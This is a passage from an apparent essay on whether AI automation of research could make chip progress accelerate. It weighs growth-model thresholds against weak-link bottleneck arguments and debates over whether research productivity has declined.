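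The loops also run at different speeds. Training a new frontier model takes about three months, while building a new fab takes years. The chip technology loop falls in between, because a better design only helps chips made afterwards, and the first of those take a few months to produce. A software improvement can reach every existing chip at once. Shulman considers this difference the main reason why automating chip design matters less than automating AI software.

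Even after production starts, the new chips are at first a small part of the total. Davidson and colleagues estimate from NVIDIA's revenue growth that fabs take about a year to make as many AI chips as already exist. If a new design is twice as good, then after a year of production the old and new chips together can run three times as many AI researchers as the old chips alone. But the number would have doubled with the old design anyway, so the new design has raised it by only 50 percent.

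Suppose the number of AI researchers depends on how good chips were one year earlier. The equation then no longer predicts infinite progress by a finite date, because last year's chips can only have run a finite number of researchers. Growth still accelerates, but ten doublings take nearly seven years instead of 3.6. Ten doublings on the old trend take 20 years, so delays weaken the case for an explosion within a few years much more than the case for returning to the old pace.

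Yudkowsky describes a physical example of the same effect, though he does not offer it as an argument about AI. In the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The reaction would have died out without the about 0.6 percent of neutrons that emerged late, so the neutron count doubled only every two minutes. With the same ratio but no late neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

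### How much of the research AI would have to do

Progress can accelerate even if AI does not replace every researcher. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive a general condition for explosive growth, meaning growth that is faster than exponential, in an economy where research in one sector makes research in others more productive. The combined feedback must be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. It includes technological feedback, as sectors improve each other's research, and economic feedback, as higher output pays for more research.

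For chips alone and with a fixed research budget, the condition is simple. Let f be the share of research inputs that AI supplies. Research effort then grows in proportion to A^f, and the production function becomes:

growth rate of A = 35% × A^(f − β)

Growth accelerates if f is larger than β, so with a β of 0.2, AI has to supply more than 20 percent of the inputs to hardware research. If researchers duplicate some of each other's work, the threshold becomes β/λ, or 1/r, which is still 20 percent when r is 5. Bloom and colleagues' industry-wide definitions imply an r between 4.6 and 7.3, which puts the threshold between 14 and 22 percent.

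Adding software research lowers the threshold slightly. Let H be the performance of chips and B the efficiency of AI software. Doubling either one doubles the number of AI researchers that a given budget can run, so that number is proportional to H × B. If AI supplies the same share f of inputs in both fields, then:

growth rate of H ∝ H^(−0.2) × (H × B)^f

growth rate of B ∝ B^(−1) × (H × B)^f

The exponent of −1 means that software has a β of 1, and therefore an r of 1, which is close to the estimates of Davidson and colleagues. For H and B to grow at constant rates h and b, the two terms on the right of each equation have to cancel out:

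0.2 × h = f × (h + b)

1 × b = f × (h + b)

Dividing the first equation by 0.2 gives h = 5f × (h + b). Adding b = f × (h + b) gives h + b = 6f × (h + b), which holds only if f is one sixth, or about 17 percent. If AI supplies more than that, growth accelerates.

When the shares differ, five times the automated share of chip research plus the automated share of software research has to exceed 1. Fully automating software research alone brings the sum to exactly 1, and also automating 5 percent of chip research raises it to 1.25. This helps explain a result in Davidson and colleagues' 2026 paper. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors produces a singularity, meaning infinite growth in the model, within six years.

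The thresholds of 20 and 17 percent depend on several assumptions. The values of β have to stay constant, but they will rise as chips approach physical limits. If r for chips fell to 2, the threshold for chip research alone would be 50 percent, and if r fell to 1, even full automation would not be enough. Improvements also have to be put to use without delay. Most importantly, f has to work as an exponent, meaning more AI thought can partly make up for a lack of equipment. If it cannot, crossing 20 percent may not be enough. The 2026 paper finds that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth as long as AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. The simplified thresholds also leave out economic feedback, which would lower them.

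AI also increases growth below the threshold. If spending on chip research grows at rate n, the growth rate of chip performance eventually settles at n/(β − f), which rises as f rises.

| Share of inputs from AI | Long-run growth if spending grows 7% a year | Long-run growth if spending grows 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35% | 5% |
| 5% | 47% | 7% |
| 10% | 70% | 10% |
| 15% | 140% | 20% |
| More than 20% | Keeps accelerating | Keeps accelerating |

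The last column is the most relevant if human researchers and money become scarce. If spending grows by only 1 percent a year, AI would have to supply about 17 percent of the inputs to restore 35 percent growth. In this model, growth accelerates without limit once AI supplies 20 percent, so AI that could restore 35 percent growth on its own would be close to making chips improve much faster than Moore's law.

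### The objection that chip research already uses better chips

Chip engineers have always used computers, which have improved enormously. If better chips help engineers design still better ones, a feedback loop already exists, yet for decades it produced only steady exponential growth.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, attributes this objection to Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on his posts. Yudkowsky replies with a thought experiment in which Intel's engineers have to work with computers from 1998, or can use computers from 2018. He guesses that the doubling time of Moore's law would change only from 18 months to 19 with the older computers, or to 17 with the newer ones, because computing power was not what limited the engineers' work.

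Yudkowsky then imagines that the engineers are software running on Intel's chips. Each time the chips become twice as fast, the engineers think twice as fast. The first doubling takes 18 months, the second nine months and the third four and a half. If the engineers ran on chips from six doublings in the future, they would make progress 64 times as fast. He concludes that engineers running on computers are different from engineers using computers.

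Yudkowsky's equation is more optimistic than the one based on Bloom and colleagues' data. Growth becomes twice as fast with every doubling of chip speed, rather than 1.74 times as fast, because he assumes that each year of the engineers' thinking time yields as much progress as a calendar year did in the past. But the industry sustained that progress only by employing more people every year. Yudkowsky presented the scenario as an illustration, not a forecast. The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that it omitted standard elements of even simple growth models.

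Tyler defended a version of the objection. He argued that Intel's chips may do little for Intel directly, but they help people everywhere write software and design equipment that Intel then uses. On this view, steady progress is the result of this feedback loop.

The two positions are compatible because a loop can exist but be too weak to reach the threshold for accelerating growth. If computers provided 10 percent of the effective inputs to past chip research, they would have sped up growth, but it would have remained exponential as long as f was smaller than β.

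Tyler's point does, however, raise the estimate of β. Bloom and colleagues measured how much companies spent on computers for research, but not how much those computers improved. If computers provided a share f of the inputs, effective research grew by 7 percent a year plus 35 percent times f. Growth stayed at 35 percent, so β must have been 0.2 + f. With f at 10 percent, β is 0.3 and r is 3.3, and the threshold for acceleration rises from 20 to 30 percent. If AI brought the total share to 60 percent, the equation would diverge after nine and a half years instead of seven. The feedback loop is therefore weaker but still strong enough to accelerate progress, unless computers already contributed much more than 10 percent.

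Jed, a commenter who had worked in process engineering at Intel for two years, wrote that more computing power led to faster progress, probably in close to direct proportion. He said engineers used detailed simulations to find the circuits that limited a chip's speed, and better simulations let them leave smaller safety margins. Intel could not use more processors instead of faster ones, because few people could write software that ran well on many at once.

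Yudkowsky asked Jed to estimate the effect on Moore's law. Jed guessed that with computers from ten years in the future, Intel could go through a design cycle hundreds of times faster. But he assumed no speedup in developing new manufacturing processes, which required many physical experiments. He called this assumption very conservative. The manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, so in Jed's scenario, Intel would produce better and more radical designs, but the number of transistors would not grow any faster.

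## The case that tasks AI cannot speed up would set the pace

The physical experiments in Jed's scenario are a weak link, a necessary task whose slow pace limits total output however fast the other tasks become. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford and Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University accept that AI may become extremely good at many tasks, but they expect weak links among the remaining tasks to slow its effects.

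The idea draws on the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model. The model is named after the rubber seals that stiffened in cold weather and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 (*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, Conversable Economist blog, 2026). Charles Jones writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. A person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can invert it almost instantly.

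### Why unlimited output on most tasks is not enough

The 20 percent threshold for accelerating progress assumes that more AI thought can always make up for some missing equipment. In economic terms, the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, instead assume that σ is below 1, which makes every task essential. If all tasks are equally important and x is the output of each, their formula becomes:

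total output = (average of x^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is below 1, the exponent on x is negative, so a task's term in the average shrinks to zero as its output grows without limit. The terms for the other tasks remain, so total output stays finite.

With σ at 0.5, the exponent is −1, and the formula simplifies to:

total output = 1 / (average of 1/x)

A project whose steps happen one after another works the same way, with 1/x as the time each step takes. Speeding up one step saves at most the time that step used to take. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, as Benjamin Jones (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*.

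Suppose research consists of ten equally important tasks, each with an output x of 1, and AI makes the output of nine of them effectively unlimited. The average of 1/x falls from 1 to 0.1. Research output is the inverse of that average, so it rises tenfold. Better AI cannot raise it further while the tenth task's output stays at 1.

This result holds if the tenth task keeps the resources it had before, such as a fixed amount of machine time. But if people used to do all ten tasks, those who did the first nine can now help with the tenth. That task gets ten times as much labour, so its output rises to 10. The average of 1/x falls to 0.01, and research output rises a hundredfold.

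The table shows the increase in research output for other values of σ, again with 90 percent of tasks free.

| σ | Remaining input is fixed | People can move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.75 | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3 for the whole economy and take cognitive work to be a third of GDP. They calculate that unlimited productivity in all cognitive work would raise GDP by less than a fifth if the rest of the economy kept the same workers and equipment. If the workers and equipment now used for cognitive work could all move to the remaining tasks, the gain would be nearly 80 percent.

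### Machine time and labour in chip research

Chip research has both kinds of bottleneck. In circuit design, the remaining tasks may be ones people do, such as deciding what a new chip should do, and engineers with less other work can learn them. In process development, the remaining task may be running test wafers, and extra engineers cannot get more wafers out of a machine that already runs around the clock. Charles Jones's slides for a February 2026 talk list ASML's machines as an example of a weak link.

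Companies that save on salaries can buy more machines, so a tenfold gain could grow towards a hundredfold gain over time. But machines take time to build, and if every chip company tries to buy more at the same time, prices will rise.

Even the tenfold gain is large by historical standards. At 7 percent growth a year, the industry would need about 33 years to increase its research effort tenfold and about 66 years to increase it a hundredfold. But the gain happens only once, so growth in chip density slows again unless companies keep adding the scarce input or AI takes over more tasks.

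Weak links also change the feedback loop. When σ was 1 and AI replaced 60 percent of research inputs, the equation for chip progress diverged after about 7 years. When σ is 0.5 and the other 40 percent of inputs are fixed, research effort is 1/(0.4 + 0.6/A), where A starts at 1 and represents both chip performance and the number of AI researchers.

| Increase in AI researchers | Research effort if σ is 1 | Research effort if σ is 0.5 |
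|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 10-fold | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 1,000-fold | 63 | 2.5 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.5 |

The first doubling of AI researchers gives almost the same result in both cases, so early gains from AI are weak evidence for which one is right. With β at 0.2 and σ at 0.5, growth in chip density rises from 35 percent a year to a peak of 49 percent after about four years, then drops below 35 percent after about ten. The first ten doublings of density take 19 years, about as long as on the old trend, and by then growth has fallen to 22 percent a year. In this example, AI makes up for roughly two decades of growth in human research effort but does not cause explosive growth in chip density.

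### How strong the bottlenecks in research are

The σ of 0.5 for research comes from a 2019 study by Benjamin Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor, who estimated the strength of bottlenecks in each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Their estimates of σ were below 1 in every field, with a median of about 0.5. However, they compared teams of different people, not laboratories with different machines. Jones thinks the same principles apply to machines, but σ for chip research could be quite different.

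Benjamin Jones also argues from experience. Inverting one large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, yet progress in economics has not sped up nearly as much. Telescopes and microscopes are far better than human eyes, but they did not make progress accelerate dramatically either.

Materials science has a similar case. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, proposed about ten times as many stable materials as researchers already knew. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Benjamin Jones (2026) welcomed this as a way to direct researchers to promising candidates. But he pointed out that choosing a direction is often the start of the research, and that many other tasks have to follow before anyone can use a new material.

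Jones and Tonetti find further support in computers' share of income in US private business, which fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent even though computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper. This evidence covers the whole economy, however, and chip designers may make better use of extra computing than the average business does.

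Benjamin Jones applies the weak-link model to research with a fixed budget. He assumes a third of research spending goes to equipment, materials and buildings, and the rest to people. If AI had unlimited productivity, research would be up to 225 times as fast if AI took over 90 percent of human tasks, but at most four times as fast if it took over only 25 percent.

The figure of 225 assumes that all the equipment also becomes infinitely productive. Jones cautions that experimental machines would make such gains even harder to achieve. The same formula shows how much these machines matter when AI takes over 90 percent of human tasks.

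| What remains a bottleneck | Money can move to the remaining tasks | Remaining inputs are fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The last 10 percent of human tasks | 225 times as fast | 15 times |
| Those tasks and half of equipment and materials | 18 times | 4.3 times |
| Those tasks and all equipment and materials | 6 times | 2.5 times |

Equipment therefore makes more difference than the quality of the AI. Jones calculates that even infinitely good AI could not make research ten times as fast until it took over about half of human research tasks. Taking over more tasks than that greatly reduces how good the AI has to be. If AI took over 60 percent of human tasks, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive to make research ten times as fast, but at 80 percent they would have to become only about ten times as productive.

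### How Jones and Tonetti measured past automation

To forecast AI's effects on the whole economy, Jones and Tonetti first estimated how fast machines have taken over human tasks. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that finds and reads sources, to list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector. Each task had to have existed in 1950 and be something people could do in principle. They then had the chatbot estimate how far machines had taken over each task at roughly ten-year intervals.

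By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. In an average year, businesses automated 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did. In the computer and electronics industry, the rate was 4.2 percent a year.

Jones and Tonetti combined these estimates with official data on output, labour and capital. They assumed that the tasks businesses automate next require at least as much labour as the average remaining task. They found that machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. In the computer industry, the difference was at least 9.5 points.

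Giving machines new tasks was as important as improving the machines. If businesses had used machines only for the tasks machines did in 1950, total factor productivity would have grown at least 87 percent less since then.

These figures depend heavily on the chatbot's estimates. When Jones and Tonetti halved the rate of automation, the 3.6-point difference for private business fell to 0.1. They describe the paper as preliminary and plan to repeat the measurement many times. In an earlier talk, in February 2026, they put the difference at 5 points, according to Balsinde's summary of the event, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

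### Two simulations of economic growth

In Jones and Tonetti's model, research can also be automated. Companies produce ideas with the same mix of human and machine tasks as they use to produce ordinary goods. New ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, so it becomes worthwhile to use machines for more tasks. Output then rises, which pays for more research and produces more ideas. Jones and Tonetti call this feedback loop a flywheel. It is like the one for chips but runs through the whole economy.

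In the first simulation, AI continues the pattern of automation in private business since 1950. Economic growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. Jones and Tonetti also tried versions in which machines eventually take over every task and versions in which about 3 percent of tasks always need people. The results are indistinguishable for the first 75 years.

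In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060. If some essential tasks always need people, income never becomes infinite. Even if machines can eventually do every essential task, income takes about 40 years to become infinite, because people still do some of those tasks until then.

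The exact numbers are likely to change. Newer results in Charles Jones's slides from May 2026 show growth of 13 percent by 2040 in the second simulation, which he calls "Moore's Law everywhere". The first simulation narrowly misses the condition for explosive growth, so a small change in its assumptions could eventually produce an explosion there too, though a quick one would require much larger changes.

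### What the simulations imply for chips

Neither simulation predicts how fast chips will improve. The second models what would happen if the rest of the economy became like the computer industry, not what would happen if AI sped up the computer industry itself. Many of the model's weak links also would not delay a new process node. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that may need people for decades include running a kindergarten class and rewiring a renovated building.

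Slow economic growth is compatible with very fast progress in chips. For decades, transistor counts grew 35 percent a year while income per person in the US grew about 2 percent. Benjamin Jones describes this as a "double bottleneck", in which slow tasks limit progress within each field and slow fields limit economic growth. Chip research faces only the first bottleneck. It is also small enough to draw workers and money from other industries, which the economy as a whole cannot do.

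The returns to research are also higher for chips than in the simulations. Each doubling of cumulative research produces 1.4 doublings of machine productivity in the first simulation and 3.3 in the second. For chips, it produces about 5 doublings of transistor counts. Chip research could therefore speed up more than in either simulation if AI can do most of the work.

The way weak links limit progress does carry over to chips. If AI takes over everything except physical tests, and the tests do not get faster or more numerous, research effort eventually reaches a ceiling, even if the number of AI researchers grows fast.

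### The race between automation and bottlenecks

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues expect explosive growth despite bottlenecks if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. Jones and Tonetti's model also allows for this, so the two groups disagree mostly about how quickly AI will take over those tasks.

In the worked example, AI can already do most tasks almost for free and takes over a further share of the remaining ones each year. With σ at 0.5, research output grows twice as fast as the remaining tasks shrink if people can move between tasks, and only as fast as they shrink if the inputs are fixed. With a constant research budget, keeping chip density growing at 35 percent requires research output to grow by 7 percent a year. AI would therefore have to take over 3.5 percent of the remaining tasks each year if people can move between tasks, and 7 percent if the inputs are fixed.

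For comparison, Jones and Tonetti's estimate for the computer industry is 4.2 percent a year, although it covers production as well as research. That would be enough if people can move but not if the inputs are fixed. With σ at 0.3, the required rate rises to about 5 percent if people can move and 16 percent if the inputs are fixed. Chip companies were already automating research, so the new gains have to come on top of whatever that automation contributed to Moore's law.

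### Criticism of the model and its calibration

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) considers Jones and Tonetti's work a reasonable way to measure past automation but not a good guide to the effects of AI. In their model, a single stock of ideas improves all tasks, but Coey argues that companies have strong incentives to aim their research at bottlenecks. If test wafers held up chip research, for example, companies would put more effort into simulations that reduce the number of tests.

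This could weaken a bottleneck considerably. But chip companies have had the same incentive for decades, and the tasks that are still bottlenecks may be unusually hard to improve. The argument therefore holds only if AI finds shortcuts that people could not find or afford.

Coey points out that the model does not separate AI research from other research, so AI cannot improve itself faster than the economy improves machines in general. It also leaves out digital workers that companies could add by buying more computing, which would relieve the shortage of human labour. Adding either feature would make growth faster, but Coey has not built a model that includes them and acknowledges that proposing extensions is much easier than building them. For chips, these features would help most where human labour is scarce and least where machine time is scarce.

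The blog Bayesian Investor questions the fixed list of tasks and the use of past data to predict how soon machines will take them over. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. The blog forecasts that robots will match human workers at general tasks around 2030 and that the economy will grow at least 30 percent a year by 2040. On this view, the past rate of automation cannot be used to predict the future rate, because earlier machines had to be built for one task at a time.

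Jones and Tonetti kept the list of tasks fixed to simplify the model. They treat inventions as new ways to do old tasks, as when a tractor replaced an ox for tilling soil. Allowing new tasks would not necessarily speed up growth. When every task is essential, a new one can become another bottleneck. Benjamin Jones notes that new research tools can also create new work for people.

Bayesian Investor argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. This does not follow for chip research. If robots replace every technician but the number of lithography machines stays fixed, a low σ still limits progress. The bottleneck may even be harder to remove, since moving workers to the remaining tasks no longer helps. Bayesian Investor does expect other weak links, such as energy, to limit growth after 2030.

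### Evidence that would favour each side

If AI makes circuit design several times as fast but new process nodes arrive no sooner, that would support the weak-link view. If both speed up together, either bottlenecks are weaker than these economists think or AI is removing them quickly. The time from an idea to a working process is more informative than the number of designs or candidate materials AI produces, because AI can produce many more of them without the rest of the work getting faster.

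Research budgets could also be used to test whether σ is below 1. If it is, and AI keeps getting cheaper at a fixed set of tasks, companies will spend a shrinking share of their budgets on those tasks and a growing share on whatever remains scarce, such as test wafers. If σ is above 1, the share spent on those tasks will grow. Total spending on AI cannot distinguish these cases, because it also rises when AI takes over more kinds of work.

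Benjamin Jones proposes measuring bottlenecks directly. Researchers would divide a project into tasks, compare AI with people on each one, and vary the resources for individual tasks to see how the final result changes. A chip company could give some teams ten times as much computing and others ten times as much access to test equipment. If extra computing stopped helping long before extra test equipment did, adding AI researchers would achieve little without more test equipment.

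## The case that research has not become less productive

Forecasters who expect AI to speed up chip progress and economists who expect weak links to limit it both accept that each doubling of chip density takes more research than the last. Other economists doubt that research has become less productive, partly because of evidence from patents across the whole US economy. Other critics dispute how Bloom and colleagues measured progress and research effort in chips.

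### Patents per research dollar

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier work merged two steps. Companies first get ideas by spending money on research, and those ideas then raise output. A fall in growth per researcher could come from either step.

To measure the first step, they matched US patents from 1977 to 2021 with Census Bureau records of nearly every private US company with employees. Because patents differ in value, they also counted citations from other companies' patents. Third, they counted "breakthrough" patents, whose text shares little with earlier patents but much with later ones.

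Companies' research spending, adjusted for consumer prices, rose 2.9-fold over about four decades, and patents per research dollar rose about 1.5-fold. Citations and breakthroughs per dollar also ended higher than they started. Bloom and colleagues instead divide spending by skilled wages, which tend to rise faster than consumer prices, so their method would probably show an even larger increase in patents per researcher.

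Fort and colleagues also estimated how many more patents an individual company gets when it spends more on research. The elasticity of patents to research, which is the percentage change in patents when research spending rises by one percent, went from 0.26 in the late 1970s to 0.48 by the mid-2010s. Even at the later value, a company that doubles its research spending tends to get only about 40 percent more patents. This elasticity is closer to λ than to β, since it describes what a company gains by expanding its research at a given moment.

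In a third test, Fort and colleagues checked whether companies got fewer patents over time from the same amount of research. They ran 18 versions with different measures of patents and research, and only two showed a clear decline. But one of those two is the most conventional version, which compares the number of patents granted with research spending.

### Turning patents into growth

For the second step, Fort and colleagues compared companies' patents with their sales. When a company's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in 1977–1982 and 3.7 points faster in 2012–2017. The link between patents and growth therefore grew stronger, and the decline in growth came from the part that patents do not account for.

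The table adds up their five-year results for the sales growth of patenting companies, in percentage points. "Other factors" include the state of the economy and the size and age of companies. Rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| | Total sales growth | Predicted by patents | Predicted by employment | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1987 | 7 | 5 | 10 | −7 |
| 1987–1997 | 38 | 3 | 11 | 25 |
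| 1997–2007 | 25 | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| 2007–2017 | 0 | 4 | 0 | −4 |

In the last decade, patents predicted 4 points of growth, but other factors cancelled it out. Fort and colleagues suggest that companies may now benefit less from each other's ideas, perhaps because large companies have become better at excluding rivals. They also note that their data omit sales by companies' foreign operations and so may understate the earnings from US research.

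One possible reading of the evidence, listed in Conversable Economist's *Is It Getting Harder for Research to Boost Productivity* (2020), is that the economy has plenty of ideas but makes poor use of them. New ideas may be slow to become products and to spread between companies. If so, adding many more researchers, human or AI, would address the wrong problem. Helping companies adopt existing ideas, or making it easier for new competitors to enter, would do more for growth.

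But the table also shows a version of the decline that Bloom and colleagues describe. Research spending nearly tripled, yet patents predicted about as much growth in the last decade as in the first, so each research dollar contributed less growth through patents.

A company's patent stock can grow more slowly even if patents are no harder to get. Suppose a company has 100 patents and its researchers add ten a year. Its patent stock grows by 10 percent in the first year, but by only 5 percent once it has 200 patents. The growth rate has halved even though each researcher still produces as many patents a year. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that their results predict that more research will produce more patents each year, but not necessarily make the patent stock grow faster.

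If the patent stock were the level of technology in the idea production function, a constant number of patents per researcher would mean a β of 1, a much steeper decline in research productivity than the 0.2 estimated for chips. If each patent instead improved technology by a fixed percentage, patents per researcher would measure research productivity, which would then have risen. Counting patents cannot settle which assumption is closer to the truth.

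### Conflicting evidence from manufacturing

In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) reach a similar conclusion without using patents. They estimate from Census data that the extra revenue US manufacturers get from additional research has doubled since the 1970s. They also ask why companies kept raising their research budgets if research productivity was falling by 8 to 10 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues would answer that, for chips, demand grew fast enough to justify the cost.

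Ando and colleagues attribute weak overall growth to rivalry between companies. Research helps the company that does it but makes competitors' products obsolete sooner. This could explain how each chip company can earn good returns on research even as the industry's research spending grows. If two companies each develop their own process for the same node, both may need the research to keep their customers, but the best available chips advance by only one node.

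By contrast, Lashkari and Pearce (2026) conclude in *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown* that research productivity fell. Labour productivity in US manufacturing grew by about 3.5 percent a year from 1987 to 2007 and hardly at all from 2010 to 2022, although companies spent more on research. The same percentage increase in research went with a larger productivity gain before 2007 than over the whole period. Productivity growth slowed at both large and small companies, in fast-growing industries such as computers and electronics as well as in the rest of manufacturing.

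The two studies use different companies, years and methods, which may explain why they disagree. Neither measures how fast chips improved. A chip designed in California and made in Taiwan can be a large technical advance but add little to US factory output.

### Criticisms of the Moore's law estimate

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) criticise the chip estimate in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, which they published with a reply from Bloom and colleagues.

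Guzey and colleagues mainly object that Bloom and colleagues measure progress in percentage improvements, when an idea might instead add a fixed number of transistors. The yearly increase in the transistor count was about 1.16 million times as large in 2014 as in 1971. There were 18 times as many researchers, so by this measure research productivity rose about 64,000-fold.

The arithmetic is correct, but the choice of unit does not change what more researchers would achieve. With a β of 0.2, each doubling of chip density lowers the percentage improvement per researcher by 13 percent and raises the number of transistors each researcher adds by 74 percent. Both results come from the same equation, which implies that growth would slow from 35 percent a year if the number of researchers stayed fixed. If each idea added a fixed number of transistors, β would be 1, and the 18-fold increase in researchers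 would have raised the number of transistors added each year only 18-fold.

Guzey and colleagues also correctly object that the unit changes between fields. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues count years of life saved, because life expectancy has tended to rise by a steady number of years rather than a steady percentage. They explain this choice and give no β for medicine, so the choice does not affect the estimate for chips.

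A related complaint is that fitting the unit to the historical trend makes the result depend only on the number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues do assume 35 percent growth every year instead of measuring it. However, the 1.16-million-fold increase that Guzey and colleagues calculate is equivalent to about 32 percent a year, and they agree that transistor counts grew exponentially. That difference is too small to matter next to an 18-fold rise in research effort.

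Guzey and colleagues also reject total factor productivity as a measure of innovation. US total factor productivity fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. This objection is a serious problem for the estimates that cover the whole economy, and it weakens the alternative estimate for chips that uses the industry's total factor productivity. It does not apply to transistor counts, which Guzey and colleagues use as evidence of progress.

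Transistor counts leave out much of what the industry achieved. An employee of two of the chip companies in the data wrote to Guzey and colleagues that much of the work there has nothing to do with Moore's law. Image sensors, power supplies and radio chips need their own manufacturing processes, and transistor density matters little for many of them. If the data include research on these products but not the resulting improvements, they exaggerate the fall in research productivity.

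### How far corrections could reduce the decline

Guzey and colleagues show that four adjustments, applied one after another, could eliminate the 18-fold increase in research effort. The table adds what each step would imply for β and for a fixed number of researchers, assuming λ = 1.

| Adjustment | Research effort, 1971–2014 | β | Growth with a fixed staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Rises 18-fold | 0.19 | Halves in 15 years |
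| Count only the share of research matching semiconductor patents | Rises 8-fold | 0.14 | Halves in 21 years |
| Exclude half of later semiconductor research as irrelevant to density | Rises 4-fold | 0.09 | Halves in 31 years |
| Assume the average researcher became a quarter as productive | Unchanged | 0 | Stays at 35 percent |
| Assume ageing companies halved their researchers' output | Falls by half | −0.05 | Accelerates |

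The eightfold figure is Bloom and colleagues' narrow estimate, which is probably too low. Excluding another half of the research as irrelevant is a guess, and it lowers the increase only if irrelevant research was much rarer in 1971 than in 2014. When Bloom and colleagues made a similar correction by giving conglomerates half weight, the increase became larger.

Guzey and colleagues cite research at Qualcomm, Broadcom and NVIDIA as an example of irrelevant research. These companies account for about 102,000 effective researchers in the 2014 data, and all three design chips but leave the manufacturing to others. But in the letter, the employee lists some makers of graphics chips, NVIDIA's main product, among the companies that do push density forward. Companies such as Intel also did design research in 1971, so removing designers only from the later data would understate the increase in researchers.

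The last two adjustments concern how much researchers achieved, not how many there were. Guzey and colleagues suppose that the most talented engineers moved to software and that older companies became more bureaucratic. Dividing by wages may not fully correct for the loss of talent. If bureaucracy means that a company needs twice as many people for the same improvement, research productivity has fallen, but not because of a shortage of ideas.

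Guzey and colleagues call the exercise hypothetical and think it extremely unlikely that the research needed for each doubling stayed constant. In their reply, Bloom and colleagues ask whether anyone believes that the same number of equally good researchers worked on Moore's law in 1975 and 2005. Both groups therefore agree that the number rose, but they disagree about how much.

A smaller decline in research productivity would strengthen the case for adding chip researchers. If research effort rose only fourfold, r would be about 11 instead of 5, and AI would have to supply only 9 percent of research inputs, rather than about 20 percent, for progress to accelerate. If productivity had not fallen at all, doubling the number of researchers would permanently double the growth rate.

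### Patents and transistor counts

The argument that adding researchers would address the wrong problem is harder to make for chips than for the whole economy. This is because economic growth depends on competition, regulation and whether companies adopt new ideas, while a transistor count measures a technical result that a company has already achieved in a product.

Chip patents could have become easier to get even as each doubling of transistor counts took more research. Suppose chip patents per researcher also rose 1.5-fold. With 18 times as many researchers, the industry would get 27 times as many patents a year, while transistor counts kept growing by 35 percent a year. Each patent would contribute a twenty-seventh as much to growth as before.

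It is unclear whether this happened in semiconductors. Fort and colleagues count only patents with at least one owner in the US, which probably leaves out much of the research by TSMC, Samsung and ASML. Their averages also reflect manufacturers less over time, since manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 to 12 percent. The companies that replaced them may include chip designers without factories, but they also include software companies.

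Among companies listed on the stock market, Fort and colleagues found that patents per research dollar ended lower than they began, although citations and breakthroughs per dollar rose. This result may be closer to the situation in chips, because Bloom and colleagues took their chip spending data from the same database of listed companies.

Transistor counts are the better measure of progress, but they don't show why progress took more research. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas*, a post on the Progress Forum, compares the problem to a car that needs ever more fuel to keep accelerating at the same rate, either because of its engine or because it is going uphill. In chips, the hill could be the work of getting a new transistor design through testing and into production. If most of the extra effort goes into that work, AI that only proposes more designs will help little,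 but AI that speeds up process development could help a great deal.

### Defensive research and basic research

Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that research productivity may have fallen for reasons other than ideas becoming harder to find, such as established companies doing more defensive research.

The economist Ufuk Akcigit supports this explanation in an article for the IMF (2024). Over two decades, the share of Americans involved in producing patents nearly doubled while productivity growth halved. Akcigit and William Kerr had earlier found that small businesses are more innovative for their size than large ones, and that companies often shift to protecting their position as they come to dominate a market.

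Established companies may also hire researchers defensively, to keep them from working for challengers. Fernandez-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025) argue in *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction* that this helps explain why the US had more and better-paid researchers but slower productivity growth between 1929 and 2020.

In *No, Market Leaders Are Not Driving Declines in Innovation and Economic Dynamism* (2024), the think tank ITIF disputes a report that blames market leaders for hoarding patents. ITIF says the model behind that report assumes that market power harms innovation.

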